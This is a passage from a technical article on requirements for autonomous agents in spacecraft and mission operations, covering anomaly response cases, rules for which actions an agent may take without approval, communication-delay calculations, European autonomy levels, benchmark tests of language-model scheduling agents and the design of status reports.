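# Requirements for Autonomous Agents in Spacecraft and Mission Operations

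## Anomaly response and the agent's place in it

A management agent is software that monitors and controls a spacecraft or a ground system and chooses some of its actions itself. It may balance electrical loads, keep cabin air breathable, recycle water, or schedule the antennas and computers that mission control relies on. It usually works with little human help. When equipment fails, a team investigates, sometimes for weeks, while the agent keeps running much of the equipment the team is trying to understand. Requirements for such agents deal mostly with this period. They cover what the agent reports to the team, how the team directs or stops it, and what happens when its designers did not foresee the problem.

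Spaceflight engineers call a system's behavior an anomaly when it departs from what they expected and may need a response. Anomalies range from a warning light caused by a short circuit (Apollo 15) to an exploded oxygen tank (Apollo 13). Anomaly response is the team's work of noticing the anomaly, making the spacecraft safe, diagnosing the cause, working around the damage and repairing it.

### How mission control works

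About 16 to 24 flight controllers sit in the front room of NASA's mission control, each responsible for one spacecraft system or function, such as electrical power, cooling, robotics or spacewalks. They watch telemetry, the measurements the spacecraft sends to its operators, and follow flight rules, which are decisions NASA makes before a flight on matters such as when to abort. More controllers and system engineers support them from back rooms. For the International Space Station, engineers from NASA and Boeing, which built most of the station's American hardware, provide further support from the Mission Evaluation Room.

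In *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, Wu, Parisi and colleagues report that information moves between these rooms mostly by voice. A controller can call up telemetry from another system, but the display doesn't show when it becomes relevant to her. She learns that over the voice loops, which are audio channels that each serve a particular group. Shuttle controllers monitored at least four loops while talking on a primary one, and Station controllers listen to more than a dozen at once, out of thousands.

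In one observation from the Shuttle years, a controller saw an abrupt change in her data. She listened for any sign that the crew or other controllers had noticed it, gave a "heads up" to a colleague responsible for a related system, and went through possible causes with her back room. Software that changed a valve setting without telling anyone would have added a false clue to that search. A team that maintains its shared understanding by talking will miss an agent's actions unless the people who need to know hear about them.

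Controllers staff the consoles around the clock in three shifts. When a problem outlasts a shift, the operators pass the task and its history to the next group in a shift handover. For a major event, a flight director also leads a fourth group, "Team 4", which works in a conference room away from the consoles and can call on the Mission Evaluation Room and the hardware manufacturers. Team 4 then works on the problem while the console controllers run the vehicle, and the two groups keep in touch by cell phone, so an agent on the vehicle has to be useful to both.

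### From the first alarm to the workaround

*Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) divides anomaly response into five steps: monitoring and detection, diagnosis, developing and evaluating a solution, carrying it out and verifying it, and documenting the result. Real cases follow this order only loosely. *Extreme Problem Solving II* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues) reconstructs one such case, a cooling failure on the Space Station, from Mission Evaluation Room documents and public articles.

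On December 11, 2013, the pump that circulates fluid through the station's cooling loop A shut down automatically because the loop had become too cold to operate safely. About half of the station's equipment was now at risk of overheating. The flight controller for thermal control began assessing the shutdown as soon as the alarms sounded, while other controllers worked out how it might affect their own systems. The crew learned of the shutdown and, on instructions from the ground, continued their normal work. Within minutes, mission control started the procedures for recovering the pump, which have time limits. Meanwhile, ground teams worked out which critical systems had to move to backup cooling on loop B and which systems they could safely switch off (load shedding).

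Half an hour in, the loop was still colder than it should have been, even though controllers had commanded its flow control valve to bypass cooling completely. They began to troubleshoot the valve while engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room reviewed its history and the manufacturer's data, records that existed only on the ground.

Wu and colleagues studied the same event and describe the days that followed. After the pump restarted, the ground drove the valve through its full range and found a large position offset that no command could overcome. Engineers calculated how the ammonia in the loop would behave at different temperatures and pressures. Controllers tried and failed to warm the loop by moving the valve outside its normal limits. The engineers also drew up fault trees, diagrams that branch from a failure to its possible causes. The team concluded that no command from the ground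 would fix the valve and decided to replace the whole pump module on a spacewalk. Throughout this time, a failure in loop B would have left the station with no cooling.

Wu and colleagues sorted every activity in this sequence, and in five Apollo anomalies, into four kinds: stabilizing the vehicle, inquiring into what is wrong, characterizing likely causes, and applying an established procedure. The response to the cooling failure moved from stabilizing to inquiry to characterization, then repeated inquiry and characterization before applying an existing procedure. The Apollo 14 response also returned to earlier kinds of activity. About four hours before the scheduled descent to the Moon, ground controllers noticed that the lander's guidance computer held an abort command that nobody had intended. The crew reset it, but it returned. Tapping the panel around the switch cleared it, which suggested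 loose metal inside. Programmers at MIT worked on a procedure to make the computer ignore the switch, and simulations of it ended in several crashes before ground controllers had a version fit to send to the crew.

Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice in the first minute of flight and scrambled its telemetry. The fix took only minutes because one controller happened to have seen the same pattern of numbers in an old test and knew which switch would restore the telemetry.

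Six cases, which the researchers classified by their own judgment from transcripts and reports, cannot establish how often a response returns to an earlier step. They do help explain why some responses last so long. When nobody recognizes the pattern, the team has to test one explanation after another on the vehicle that keeps the crew alive, and after each failed test it has to look for a different cause. This can take longer than a shift, so the controllers who ran the first test may be off duty when the result of the third comes in.

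Some anomalies also lead to permanent workarounds. *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space*, by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, describes one from a 1997 ground test of life support equipment at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The team discovered that a flow controller's signals were reversed, so that 1 meant no flow and 0 meant flow. To save the cost of reinstalling the controller, they wrote a control procedure that compensated for the reversal. Every later shift had to know about the reversed signals, and any software that read them had to account for the reversal.

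### Eighty experts and a crew of four

Parisi and colleagues then considered the same cooling failure on a spacecraft bound for Mars, with a communication delay of 20 minutes. In the first half hour, the crew would have to make sense of more than 30 alarms from several systems. Ground controllers would not troubleshoot the valve for them, because controllers refuse to "command in the blind", that is, to change a vehicle's state based on old data. If the crew did not realize that the valve had jammed open, they might believe the loop was safe while it circulated fluid cold enough to freeze the heat exchanger and cause a disastrous ammonia leak.

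The crew would also face two opposite dangers, since equipment overheats with the pump off and the loop may freeze with it on. The time to effect, which is the time from the first sign of a problem to irreversible harm, would run out before advice from Earth could help. The researchers' timeline covers the first two hours and assumes the crew gets everything right, which they call optimistic. Because it is an exercise on paper, it can identify the decisions a crew would face but not how often a real crew would get them right.

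The crew would have to stand in for a large ground team. In *Extreme Problem Solving*, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues put it at over 80 experts in 22 console disciplines, with more than 600 years of console experience between them, or seven to eight years each. The crew often cannot see the data these experts use, and astronauts' training encourages them to follow procedures from the ground to the letter.

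NASA tracks this gap as one of 30 human system risks. In *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022) describe it essentially as the danger that a crew cannot keep its spacecraft working. They report that NASA's Human System Risk Board rated it red (high) for Mars missions and for lunar missions of more than 30 days. On shorter lunar missions and in low Earth orbit, ground teams can still handle most of the response to failures.

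The 11 crewed Apollo missions had 362 anomalies, ranging from harmless to life-threatening. Wu and colleagues class 35 of these as significant because they affected a critical system such as power or life support, used up an essential resource, or left the team uncertain, with no set procedure and possibly little time to respond. Ten of the 11 missions had significant anomalies in which the crew relied heavily on experts on the ground.

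Buckland and colleagues report an average of 1.7 significant anomalies a year on the Space Station, with three or four a year while it was new. The rate depends on which incidents are counted. Wu and colleagues found 33 significant incidents between 2002 and 2019, or about 1.8 a year. For the same years, McTigue and colleagues counted 18 incidents in vehicle subsystems that needed urgent diagnosis, or one a year. At either rate, a crew away for two or three years should expect at least a couple of incidents, and probably more because its vehicle will be new.

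None of these numbers proves that an agent would help. Buckland and colleagues list autonomous systems among the factors that can prevent anomalies, but warn that the same factors can make anomalies more frequent or severe through bad design or just added complexity. In 2021, McTigue and colleagues rejected the idea of a "mission control in a box" because people solve unfamiliar problems better than existing technology does. AI systems have become far stronger since then, so a specification should not rely on that comparison. However good an agent is at diagnosis, people still decide whether to risk a spacewalk, and they can judge that risk only if they can follow what the agent has found and done.

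### Fault protection, safe mode and management agents

Spacecraft have long carried software that acts without human approval. Fixed fault protection follows rules that engineers write in advance, each of which triggers a set response when a measurement crosses a limit. The automatic shutdown of the loop A pump was one such response. It protected the loop from the cold but left half of the station's equipment without enough cooling. People made the remaining decisions, such as what to switch off, what to move to loop B and when to restart the pump.

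Safe mode is a more drastic response, a minimal configuration that preserves a spacecraft while it waits for instructions. An uncrewed probe can often wait safely, but safe mode is less useful to a crew on a seven-month journey that cannot be resupplied. McTigue and colleagues imagine Apollo 13 happening on such a voyage and point out that stabilizing the vehicle enough to abort the mission would not have saved it.

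A management agent weighs some of the competing demands itself. In a 1997 test at Johnson Space Center, one such agent moved carbon dioxide from a crew in one chamber to a wheat crop in another, and oxygen from the wheat to the crew. For part of the test, it also had to store oxygen for about a day and send it to a waste incinerator every fourth day. The agent ran around the clock for 74 days, and Schreckenghost and colleagues report that people spent only six to eight hours a week on routine support, plus some hours for each incineration and harvest.

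Three layers of software worked in parallel inside it. The lowest was conventional closed-loop control, which compares a measurement with a target and corrects the difference. Above it, a sequencer assembled operating procedures to suit the situation. The top layer planned ahead for activities that had time limits or competed for resources. Commands passed down through the layers and results passed back up. When a command failed, the software could try to repair the problem at that layer, for instance with a different sequence or a new plan.

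This freedom to choose another course makes an agent useful, but it also makes anomaly response harder. An engineer can look up a fixed rule and know what it will do. An agent's next action depends on its goals, its current plan and its estimate of the situation, so similar readings may lead to different actions on different days. The agent can also alter the evidence. If it tops up a leaking tank whenever the pressure drops, the pressure looks normal, and the only trace of the leak is how often the agent refills the tank.

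Where the agent runs makes some difference. An agent on board has fresh measurements, but its messages may take many minutes to reach the people who know the hardware best. An agent on the ground, in charge of a network or a schedule, can reach the controllers at once, but its information about the spacecraft is as old as the telemetry.

An autonomous agent will at some point meet a situation that its models, training or procedures do not cover. Wu and Vera take it as a fact of spaceflight that automatic fault detection will miss some anomalies. A language-model agent, whose decisions or messages come from a large language model, also has limits, and they may be harder to locate because no engineer wrote them down as rules.

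### Where the requirements come from

NASA was studying how such software fits into a team well before the Space Station existed. In *Making intelligent systems team players*, Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues (1991) reported the first results of a multi-year effort to help designers of intelligent systems that manage faults in real time. They used NASA's own fault management systems as case studies and made recommendations for the systems, their displays, and a development method in which designers work out the interaction with people as part of the system instead of adding it afterwards.

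Twelve years later, Malin (2003), in *Agent-Supported Mission Operations Teamwork*, set goals for what her team at Johnson Space Center called system management agents. The agents should be easy to supervise and direct, and users should be able to move smoothly from loose oversight to close supervision and intervention. She also wanted smooth handovers across groups and shifts, where a response lasting days strains a team most.

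In 2004 the AAAI, an American society for artificial intelligence research, held a symposium on people and autonomous systems that work together for long periods. The *Preface* to the symposium papers, by the chairs James Gunderson and Cheryl Martin, describes problems that designers of a system for one short task can ignore: equipment degrades, people's needs change, obstacles appear that nobody prepared the system for, and even the mission's goals may shift.

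Among the papers in AAAI's *Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Systems over Extended Operation* was one on agents that help with anomaly response, evidently the one with the title *Interaction between Autonomous Systems and Anomaly Response Teams*. It took as its model the loose coordination that people in large operations already practice with one another, and it named three needs:

- Information for team awareness: the agent monitors itself and reports its activities, plans, goals, assessments and status.
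- Mixed initiative, or interaction in which either the person or the agent can ask, propose or steer. It lets the two solve problems jointly and complete a half-specified command, and it keeps down the effort of changing the agent's actions and plans.
- Safe interruption and resumption: the team can break off one of the agent's tasks, and the agent can take it up again safely even though the situation has changed in the meantime.

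The paper added that a safety-conscious agent could identify assumptions and simulate a proposed workaround to check for risks before anyone tries it. All this is a design argument unsupported by experiment, and its strength is how well it fits cases such as the cooling failure.

Three properties follow, and the 2013 case can illustrate them. Suppose that an agent had been managing the station's electrical loads that December.

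An agent is communicative if it tells the right people what it is doing, what it plans, what it assumes and what it cannot do. A communicative agent would have told the thermal controller which loads it had shed and that it was counting on loop A to come back within, say, an hour. This is the first of the three needs, extended to include the agent's assumptions and limits because a mistake about either can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

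The agent is controllable if the team can direct, limit, interrupt and override it with little effort, which covers the second and third needs. The effort must be small because a controller who is monitoring a dozen voice loops and racing to complete a recovery procedure will not use a control that takes ten minutes to set up. Control includes setting the agent's authority, meaning the actions it may take without asking a person. The agent has adjustable autonomy if the team can change, during operation, how much it decides for itself. A transfer of control occurs when a task passes between the agent and a person, in either direction.

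An agent is predictable if the team can foresee what it will do well enough to plan around it. Before the engineers drove the valve through its full range, they would have wanted to know whether the agent would react to the temperature swing by shedding more loads or by switching back on the ones they had just turned off. Predictability is not one of the three needs in the 2004 paper, but two of them depend on it, because a report of the agent's plans is of little use if the agent then does something else, and nobody will interrupt a task if they cannot foresee how it will resume. McTigue and colleagues want an onboard system to be a good team member, with observability, predictability and a third property printed as "detectability", most likely a slip for directability. With that correction, their list is nearly the same as this one.

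## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

A team controls an agent partly through decisions made before the flight, above all about the agent's authority. This authority is clearer if the team defines it one action at a time. A broad grant such as "power management" covers both switching off a heater and permanently disconnecting a battery, but a team may want the agent to switch off heaters within seconds and never to disconnect a battery.

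### Four rules

The people who write the specification start by listing every action the agent could take. For each one they estimate:

- the time to effect of the problem that the action addresses
- whether someone can undo the action, how, and for how long that remains possible
- the agent's measured competence, meaning how often it chose and carried out the action correctly in tests

They then give the action one of four rules:

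- Act: the agent goes ahead and keeps a record that people can look up later.
- Act and report: the agent goes ahead and immediately tells the people whose work the action affects.
- Propose and wait: the agent recommends the action, explains why, and does nothing until a named person approves.
- Never act: the agent cannot take the action, even if nobody answers and time is running out.

An agent that has proved competent at a reversible action can usually take it without asking. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard for uncrewed spacecraft written by European space agencies and industry, requires a report of every autonomous action "of operational significance", meaning one that changes the spacecraft's configuration or requires the ground to intervene. A team can use the same test to decide which actions its agent must report. If an action is hard to undo or the agent's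 record is poor, the agent should propose it and wait for approval, provided there is time. The agent should never take an action that could kill someone or lose the vehicle if the agent is wrong, or one that would widen its own authority.

Part of such a list for a crewed Mars vehicle might look like this, with invented values throughout:

| Action | Time to effect | Can someone undo it? | Correct in tests | Rule |
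|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary a cabin fan's speed within set limits | 2 hours | Yes, at once | 2,000 of 2,000 | Act |
| Switch off nonessential equipment to spare a failing battery | 4 hours | Yes, within minutes | 600 of 600 | Act and report |
| Pump water from a leaking tank into a spare | 9 days | Yes, unless the water contaminates the spare | 45 of 50 | Propose and wait |
| Vent a module's air to put out a fire | 10 minutes | No | 20 of 20 | Never act |

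During a fire, the agent may not vent the module, because someone might be inside. There is no time to ask Earth, but the crew can decide quickly enough.

Whether an action counts as reversible can depend on how the designers describe it. In *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy*, Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues present early work on LASSO, software that would keep a satellite's instruments running through minor faults instead of dropping into safe mode. They limit it to actions that are reversible or have well-understood, limited consequences. This rules out permanently switching to a backup reaction wheel, one of the spinning wheels that turn the satellite. But their sketch of responses to a faulty wheel includes switching to a backup, and they list that response as having no irreversible side effects. Both statements hold only if the software can switch back, so the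 list of responses should record how it would do that.

The hardest entries concern problems that cannot wait and that only an irreversible or untested action by the agent can solve. The team may find a reversible step that buys time, leave the decision to the crew, or write a fixed fault protection rule for that one case. Otherwise, it should decide before the flight whether to accept the risk that the agent acts wrongly or the risk that nobody acts. Situations that no rule fits need a separate procedure.

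### Is there time to ask?

"Propose and wait" only works if the answer arrives before the harm does. The wait for an answer is the sum of four times:

wait = two-way signal time + time until the next contact + time to decide + time to prepare commands

*System Engineering of Autonomous Space Vehicles* (Watson, Johnson and Trevino) gives a response time of 41 minutes for a spacecraft at Mars near its greatest distance from Earth, based on a delay of about 20 minutes each way. The other inputs here are illustrative: 180 minutes until the next contact, 60 minutes for the team to decide, and 20 minutes to prepare and check the commands.

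41 + 180 + 60 + 20 = 301 minutes, or about 5 hours

If a battery will fail in 4 hours, the team's commands will arrive an hour too late, but if a tank will empty in 9 days, the team has time for about 40 exchanges with the spacecraft.

The agent may be able to make the battery last longer. Suppose the battery holds 2,400 watt-hours and the equipment draws 600 watts, which gives the 4 hours. If the agent immediately switches off 200 watts of nonessential equipment, the battery lasts 6 hours. The answer from Earth then arrives an hour before the battery runs out, so the agent can leave riskier decisions, such as rerouting power around the battery, to the team.

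The sum of 301 minutes is optimistic because it leaves out the time the agent takes to notice the problem and the time the remedy takes to work. The team should subtract both delays from the time to effect before comparing it with the sum. The sum is also too low if the contact ends early. The spacecraft has to keep listening for two hours after it sends its report, and if the antenna on Earth moves to another mission before then, the commands wait for the next contact.

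The team may also be busy. If it can decide on one proposal an hour, the third in the queue waits three hours for a decision and about seven hours in total. *Autonomy On Orbit*, by Kratos, a company that sells satellite ground systems, recommends sizing the team for the moment when the most satellites need attention at short notice.

Near its greatest distance, Mars also passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, which can cut off contact for days. ECSS notes that a deep-space mission typically has to keep operating without the ground for 10 days plus the longest such blackout. During a gap like that, the agent can't wait for instructions from Earth about the tank that empties in 9 days either.

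Close to Earth, with continuous contact, the same team would need only 80 minutes for the battery and would have time to decide everything itself. An action may therefore need a different rule in each phase of a mission. Even close to Earth, some problems are too fast for people. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit with seconds to dodge an approaching spacecraft, and attributes the problem to a "massive light-time delay". A radio signal travels between that orbit and the ground in about an eighth of a second, so people's decisions would cause nearly all of the delay. They would have to decide in advance whether the satellite may dodge.

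The time to effect is the hardest input to obtain. *From Space to Street*, a NASA presentation (Vera, 2025), lists it among the things flight controllers weigh in a decision, along with the next-worst outcome, a possible common cause and confirming cues. NASA is still looking for software that can predict it. In January 2026, the agency asked American organizations what they could offer for AI-supported anomaly response on Mars missions, including prediction of time to effect, diagnosis with estimates of uncertainty, and new repair procedures with ways to validate them (Military Aerospace, *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*, 2026). NASA planned to evaluate the technologies partly on Space Station equipment such as power distribution, urine processors and carbon dioxide scrubbers. The request was for planning only and offered no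 contract. Until such predictions prove reliable, a team should use the short end of its estimate. If a battery may last anywhere from 4 to 9 hours, the test should use 4.

### Measuring competence

*AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on five kinds of space scheduling. The six models were Kat Coder Pro, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V3.1 Nex N1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents could query simulated satellites, write their own programs and build up a plan, which the simulator checked against limits on power, data storage and how fast a satellite can turn. Each model attempted five cases of each kind, with up to two hours per case.

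In one task, the agents divided time on the Deep Space Network, NASA's antennas for talking to distant spacecraft, among missions that wanted more than was available. On a measure of unmet requests where 0 is perfect, the agents scored 0.53 to 0.59, simple scheduling rules scored 0.87 or worse, and a specialized optimization program scored 0.30. The agents also left at least one mission with none of the time it had requested, while the program gave every mission at least a third of its request. If an agent could publish such a schedule without asking, some team might lose contact with its spacecraft.

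The results on the other tasks are a reason not to judge an agent by its general ability. Qwen3 Coder was the best at taking pairs of images for 3D maps. It captured 18% of the requested pairs, while both conventional methods captured none. In another task it filled only 29% of its mapping quotas, the worst result of the six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled all of those quotas but covered 0% of the area when the task was to photograph whole regions.

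Some failures would have misled a team that trusted the agent's conclusions. When asked to link two distant ground stations, most agents looked for one satellite that both stations could see, which the Earth's curvature usually rules out. DeepSeek V3.2 found none and concluded that the task was impossible. Kat Coder Pro passed the signal from satellite to satellite and made the link in two of five cases. Agents also tended to act before checking the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose strips of ground to photograph without finding out where the satellites would pass. In the one case the researchers reran, its coverage rose from 0% to 8% when they made it plan first and gave it a hint.

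Wang and colleagues tested small, fast models in a simple setup and expected larger ones to do better. They also didn't tune the conventional methods they wrote for four of the tasks. Far stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current agent can do. The tests also cover scheduling but not equipment failures. Still, the uneven results are a good reason to test an agent on each action it will control. A later version of the paper is titled *AstroAgentBench*.

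The number of tests matters too. Ludwig and colleagues tried two anomaly detectors on 50 simulated orbits without a fault and three with excess friction in a reaction wheel. One detector caught the friction all three times and the other missed it. But a detector that misses half of all such faults would still catch all three one time in eight. A team needs about 300 error-free trials, in conditions like those the agent will meet in flight, to show with 95% confidence that it gets an action wrong less than 1% of the time.

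### The European autonomy levels

Some specifications use levels of autonomy instead of a list of actions. ECSS, the European standards body, defines four levels, E1 to E4, for carrying out a mission. The previous edition of its standard, *Space segment operability* (2008), also had two levels for handling faults, F1 and F2.

| Level | What the spacecraft does itself |
|---|---|
| E1 | Very little; the ground controls it in real time, with some stored commands for safety |
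| E2 | Carries out a schedule of commands that the ground prepared |
| E3 | Adapts to events by starting procedures stored on board |
| E4 | Makes new plans to reach the goals it has |
| F1 | After a failure, reports it, isolates the failed equipment and enters a safe state |
| F2 | Does the same as F1, then restores its normal configuration and resumes the mission |

ECSS replaced the 2008 edition in October 2025. The new edition keeps autonomy levels E1 to E4 but drops the F1 and F2 table. It still requires the spacecraft to start recovery actions by itself, though ground controllers decide when the spacecraft leaves safe mode.

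A single autonomy level leaves out most of what a team has to decide. A spacecraft at E4 can replan, but the level doesn't indicate whether a new plan may burn fuel or switch off a radio, who would be told about it, or how well the planner performed in tests. It also doesn't cover faults. A spacecraft at E4 and F1 would rearrange its observations freely, but would stop at the first serious failure and wait for help.

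The standard's detailed requirements are more useful. The ground must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off separately, and a disabled function stays off in normal modes until the ground re-enables it. Each mission also sets a minimum reaction time for the ground, with separate values for critical and noncritical phases, and no situation may require the ground to respond faster. Designers apply the timing test by setting this minimum. If they set it at 5 hours, the spacecraft must handle anything that needs a response sooner. ECSS wrote these rules for uncrewed spacecraft, so they do not provide for a crew that could decide instead.

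### Whether the crew or the ground decides

An agent that proposes actions and waits for approval needs someone available to approve them. In *Leading Autonomous Component Teams in Multiteam Systems*, Bauer, Carter and Landon asked 31 current and former members of NASA's mission control how authority should shift on the way to Mars. In interviews of about an hour, each person recalled an unexpected problem that several teams had solved together, then considered how that teamwork would have to change. The researchers grouped the answers into themes, which an independent expert refined.

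Most or all interviewees agreed that the crew would need more autonomy, but they differed on how to provide it. Roughly half favored more automation on board or clearer, self-contained messages from the ground. "Software absolutely has to take care of your problems," one said. The other half wanted the crew to have more authority, supported by trust built with controllers before launch. Nearly half asked for more training, usually as an alternative to automation. One of them described a software update that had introduced a bug despite years of verification, and worried about relying on automation instead of the people in the vehicle.

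One interviewee said the crew might secure a failed system by themselves, probably by shutting it down, and the ground would then prepare and send up a complete recovery plan. Vera expects a similar division, with the ground managing everything that is not urgent. Based on the figures above, the crew would decide what to do about the battery, and the ground would decide what to do about the tank.

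These are opinions from people who work on the ground, about a mission nobody has flown. Bauer and colleagues do not break the answers down by task, and they conclude that no single balance between automation and crew training will suit every case. A specification can therefore state, for each action under "propose and wait", whether the crew or the ground approves it in each mission phase, and whose decision stands if they disagree. The team may also need to change an entry during the flight, for instance while someone works on the equipment by hand.

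### How much to delegate

Writers on spaceflight disagreed in 2026 about how much AI should decide. In the opinion piece *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) argues that satellite fleets are becoming too large for human operators. Halliwell is a former technology chief of the satellite operator SES and now invests in space companies. The article's summary is more cautious than its title, stating that AI will "soon" be able to help.

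Ghonhee Lee of Katalyst Space, which is preparing to dock a spacecraft autonomously with a NASA observatory, told an industry panel that trust is not what limits autonomy. He cited autonomous cruise missiles as proof that engineers know how to validate such systems (SatNews, 2026). The mining company AstroForge plans to give its spacecraft the most autonomy. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) describes a mission that would receive no commands from the ground after it separates from its rocket.

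Tremper (2026), by contrast, argues in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI is not yet intelligent enough to deal with the unknown and keep travelers safe. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, summarizes the case that AI handles unprecedented events badly, so it should do the heavy computation while human experts make the final decisions. A writer in *The Planetary Report* also finds AI methods hard to trust.

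The two sides are partly discussing different spacecraft. Halliwell writes about large fleets, where a mistake may lose one satellite and the same faults recur often enough for an agent to build a record. Tremper writes about crews who meet a fault for the first time. A team that sets the agent's authority separately for each action can agree with both.

Lee and Camp disagree on whether tests can show that an agent will cope with unforeseen situations. Lee's comparison with a cruise missile does not help much, because a missile flies for a few hours on a task its designers know well, while a spacecraft may operate for years as its equipment wears out. But Camp's argument for leaving decisions to experts assumes that they can answer in time. If the battery will fail in 4 hours and an answer takes 5, the only options are the agent, a fixed rule and whatever a small crew can work out. The danger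 of unforeseen situations is therefore a good reason to limit the agent to reversible steps rather than forbid it to act at all.

### Teammate or supervised tool

A related dispute is whether to treat the agent as a teammate or a supervised tool. Vera writes of a "crew-system team" that will have to take over work now done by experts on the ground, such as catching the crew's errors and tracking major changes in the vehicle. Software that only answers questions could not do this. Kratos describes a supervised tool, with satellites that largely manage themselves and operators who step in when anomalies arise. Bell, a guest on a TWiT podcast, combined the two views. He stressed that flight software has narrowly defined authority today, but imagined a future AI with a personality that would support astronauts' mental well-being.

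The case for a teammate is mostly about communication, since an agent that reports what it has noticed without being asked is more useful to a busy crew than one they have to keep checking. But the word "teammate" encourages people to trust software as they would a colleague. People tend to assume that a colleague who is good at one job can do similar ones and will notice when she can't. In the AstroReason-Bench tests, however, a model could be the best of six at one scheduling task and the worst at another. Vera himself warns that people and AI fail in different ways, and he lists the means to inhibit the vehicle's autonomy among the things a crew will need.

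Neither side offers an experiment comparing the two approaches, but a specification can use both. The agent can speak up like a teammate while having only the narrow authority of a tool. The team can widen that authority for a particular action when test results for that action justify it, regardless of how helpful the agent has been otherwise.

### Sample requirements (author's own)

The numbers are illustrative, and each mission should substitute its own.

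1. The agent shall not take an action under "act" or "act and report" until it has completed 300 consecutive representative trials of that action without an error. Any change to the agent's software or model restarts the count.
2. In a simulation with a 41-minute two-way signal time and 180 minutes until the next contact, the agent shall respond to each listed fault that would cause irreversible harm within 301 minutes. Using only actions under "act" or "act and report", it shall either remove the danger or delay the harm until at least 60 minutes after commands from Earth could arrive.
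3. In a simulation in which neither the crew nor the ground answers for 10 days, the agent shall take no action under "propose and wait" or "never act".

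## Specifying status reports and alerts

A team that lets an agent take some actions without asking still needs to know what the agent did. The operators who need this information are often busy with other work, and some have only recently come on shift. They use the agent's reports to choose which explanation to test next, so a missing or misleading report can delay them by hours.

### What a report contains

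A useful report covers the agent's current activity, its plan, the goal behind the plan, its assessment of the situation, its assumptions and its health. This information comes from different parts of the software. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues) traces how information moved between the planner, the sequencer and the bottom control layer of the life support agent at Johnson Space Center.

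The planner passed each task to the sequencer when it was due to start. The sequencer broke the task into single actions, and the bottom layer turned each action into a command. The bottom layer also monitored the command's effect, such as a valve reaching its closed position. Confirmed effects were recorded in the sequencer's memory and then in the planner's. The planner's record changed last, so a report based on it alone could list a task as under way while the valve was stuck.

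For an agent that is testing a nitrogen tank for leaks, the six items might look like this:

| Item | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current activity | Bottom layer and sequencer | Tank 2 isolated for a leak test; valve confirmed closed at 14:00 |
| Plan | Planner | Record pressure down to 185 psi, then reopen the tank |
| Goal | The team's instructions, stored in the planner | Find out why tank 2 needs frequent refills |
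| Assessment | Sequencer's memory and any diagnostic software | Pressure is falling; cause unknown |
| Assumptions | Conditions the plan depends on | Nobody will need nitrogen from tank 2 before 17:00 |
| Own health | A separate monitor | Newest reading is 4 seconds old; backup pressure sensor offline |

Assumptions are the hardest item to obtain because an agent can work without a list of them. Its designers have to go through each type of plan, find the conditions that must stay true, and make the software report them. The Johnson engineers did similar work for simpler items. They had to add code to export the agent's actions and assessments, because the agent could control the equipment without exporting them.

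The report also has to use the team's vocabulary. The control software might label a valve "v0102", while the engineers called it the blower valve. They also had names for operating modes that the software didn't use. Schreckenghost and colleagues put these translations in the user interface, which keeps the control software simpler. The original identifier should still be one click away, because engineers will need it to check the telemetry.

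### Four products from one record

Flight controllers, on-call engineers and investigators need this information in different forms:

- Live status is a display that a controller can read at a glance. It shows all six items as they stand now.
- An alert interrupts someone. It states what happened, what the agent is doing about it, what the recipient has to decide and how long they have.
- A shift handover report covers the past eight hours or so for people who were not there, including which explanations the team has ruled out and why.
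- The history is the complete record of measurements, commands and messages, which investigators search weeks later with questions nobody thought of at the time.

A specification that asks only for "status reporting" is likely to produce a single stream of messages that serves none of its readers well. Someone responding to an alert needs a message short enough to read quickly, but someone reconstructing what happened also needs a record of events that seemed too unimportant at the time to trigger an alert.

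The Johnson engineers learned that summaries need to be planned in advance. Since nobody was watching most of the time, the software had to record short-lived events as they occurred. To understand a situation quickly, a supervisor needed to see trends in air and water production and consumption, each control action with its intended and actual effects, and past anomalies with the steps the agent had taken to resolve them.

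Storage limits can leave useful readings out of the history. A later Johnson system logged measurements less often when conditions were quiet, to keep its files small. A slow leak looks quiet for days, so this rule thins out the readings an investigator would want. It is safer to record at the full rate and thin the data only after a set period, say 30 days, unless someone has opened an investigation.

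### Instructions that controllers write themselves

Designers cannot foresee every event that a team will want to know about. Malin and her colleagues therefore built the Intelligent Briefing and Response Assistant (IBRA), a program that monitors a stream of data and follows instructions written by flight controllers. Each instruction specifies a pattern in the data, such as a pressure reaching a certain value, and one or more actions that it triggers. These actions can include collecting more data, making a log entry, producing a report or notifying someone.

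A controller builds an instruction in an editor by choosing a trigger and picking actions from a palette. Instructions can switch one another on and off, so a set of them can follow a whole procedure. Controllers can also open an existing instruction to see how it works, copy it and change it, all without asking a software developer.

Malin's slides demonstrate this with a nitrogen tank whose only symptom was that it had refilled several times in 24 hours. The leak test was to fill the tank, stop refilling it and time the loss of pressure. In a 2003 demonstration with a simulated life support system, a controller and a management agent agreed in a short dialogue when to start a similar test, and IBRA logged the results.

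For the nitrogen tank, IBRA needed one instruction per data point. When the pressure reached the chosen value, the instruction calculated the rate of loss since the previous point, wrote it in the log, and saved the time and pressure for the next calculation. Other instructions could then report a leak if the rate was too high and no leak if it was normal.

### One more reading

The original procedure recorded the pressure at the start, at 190 psi (pounds per square inch) and at 185 psi. In the demonstration, the controller reviewed the instructions and added a point at 187 psi for extra precision. The following invented times illustrate what the extra point can reveal.

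Suppose that the pressure falls from 190 to 185 psi in 2.5 hours:

(190 − 185) / 2.5 = 2 psi per hour

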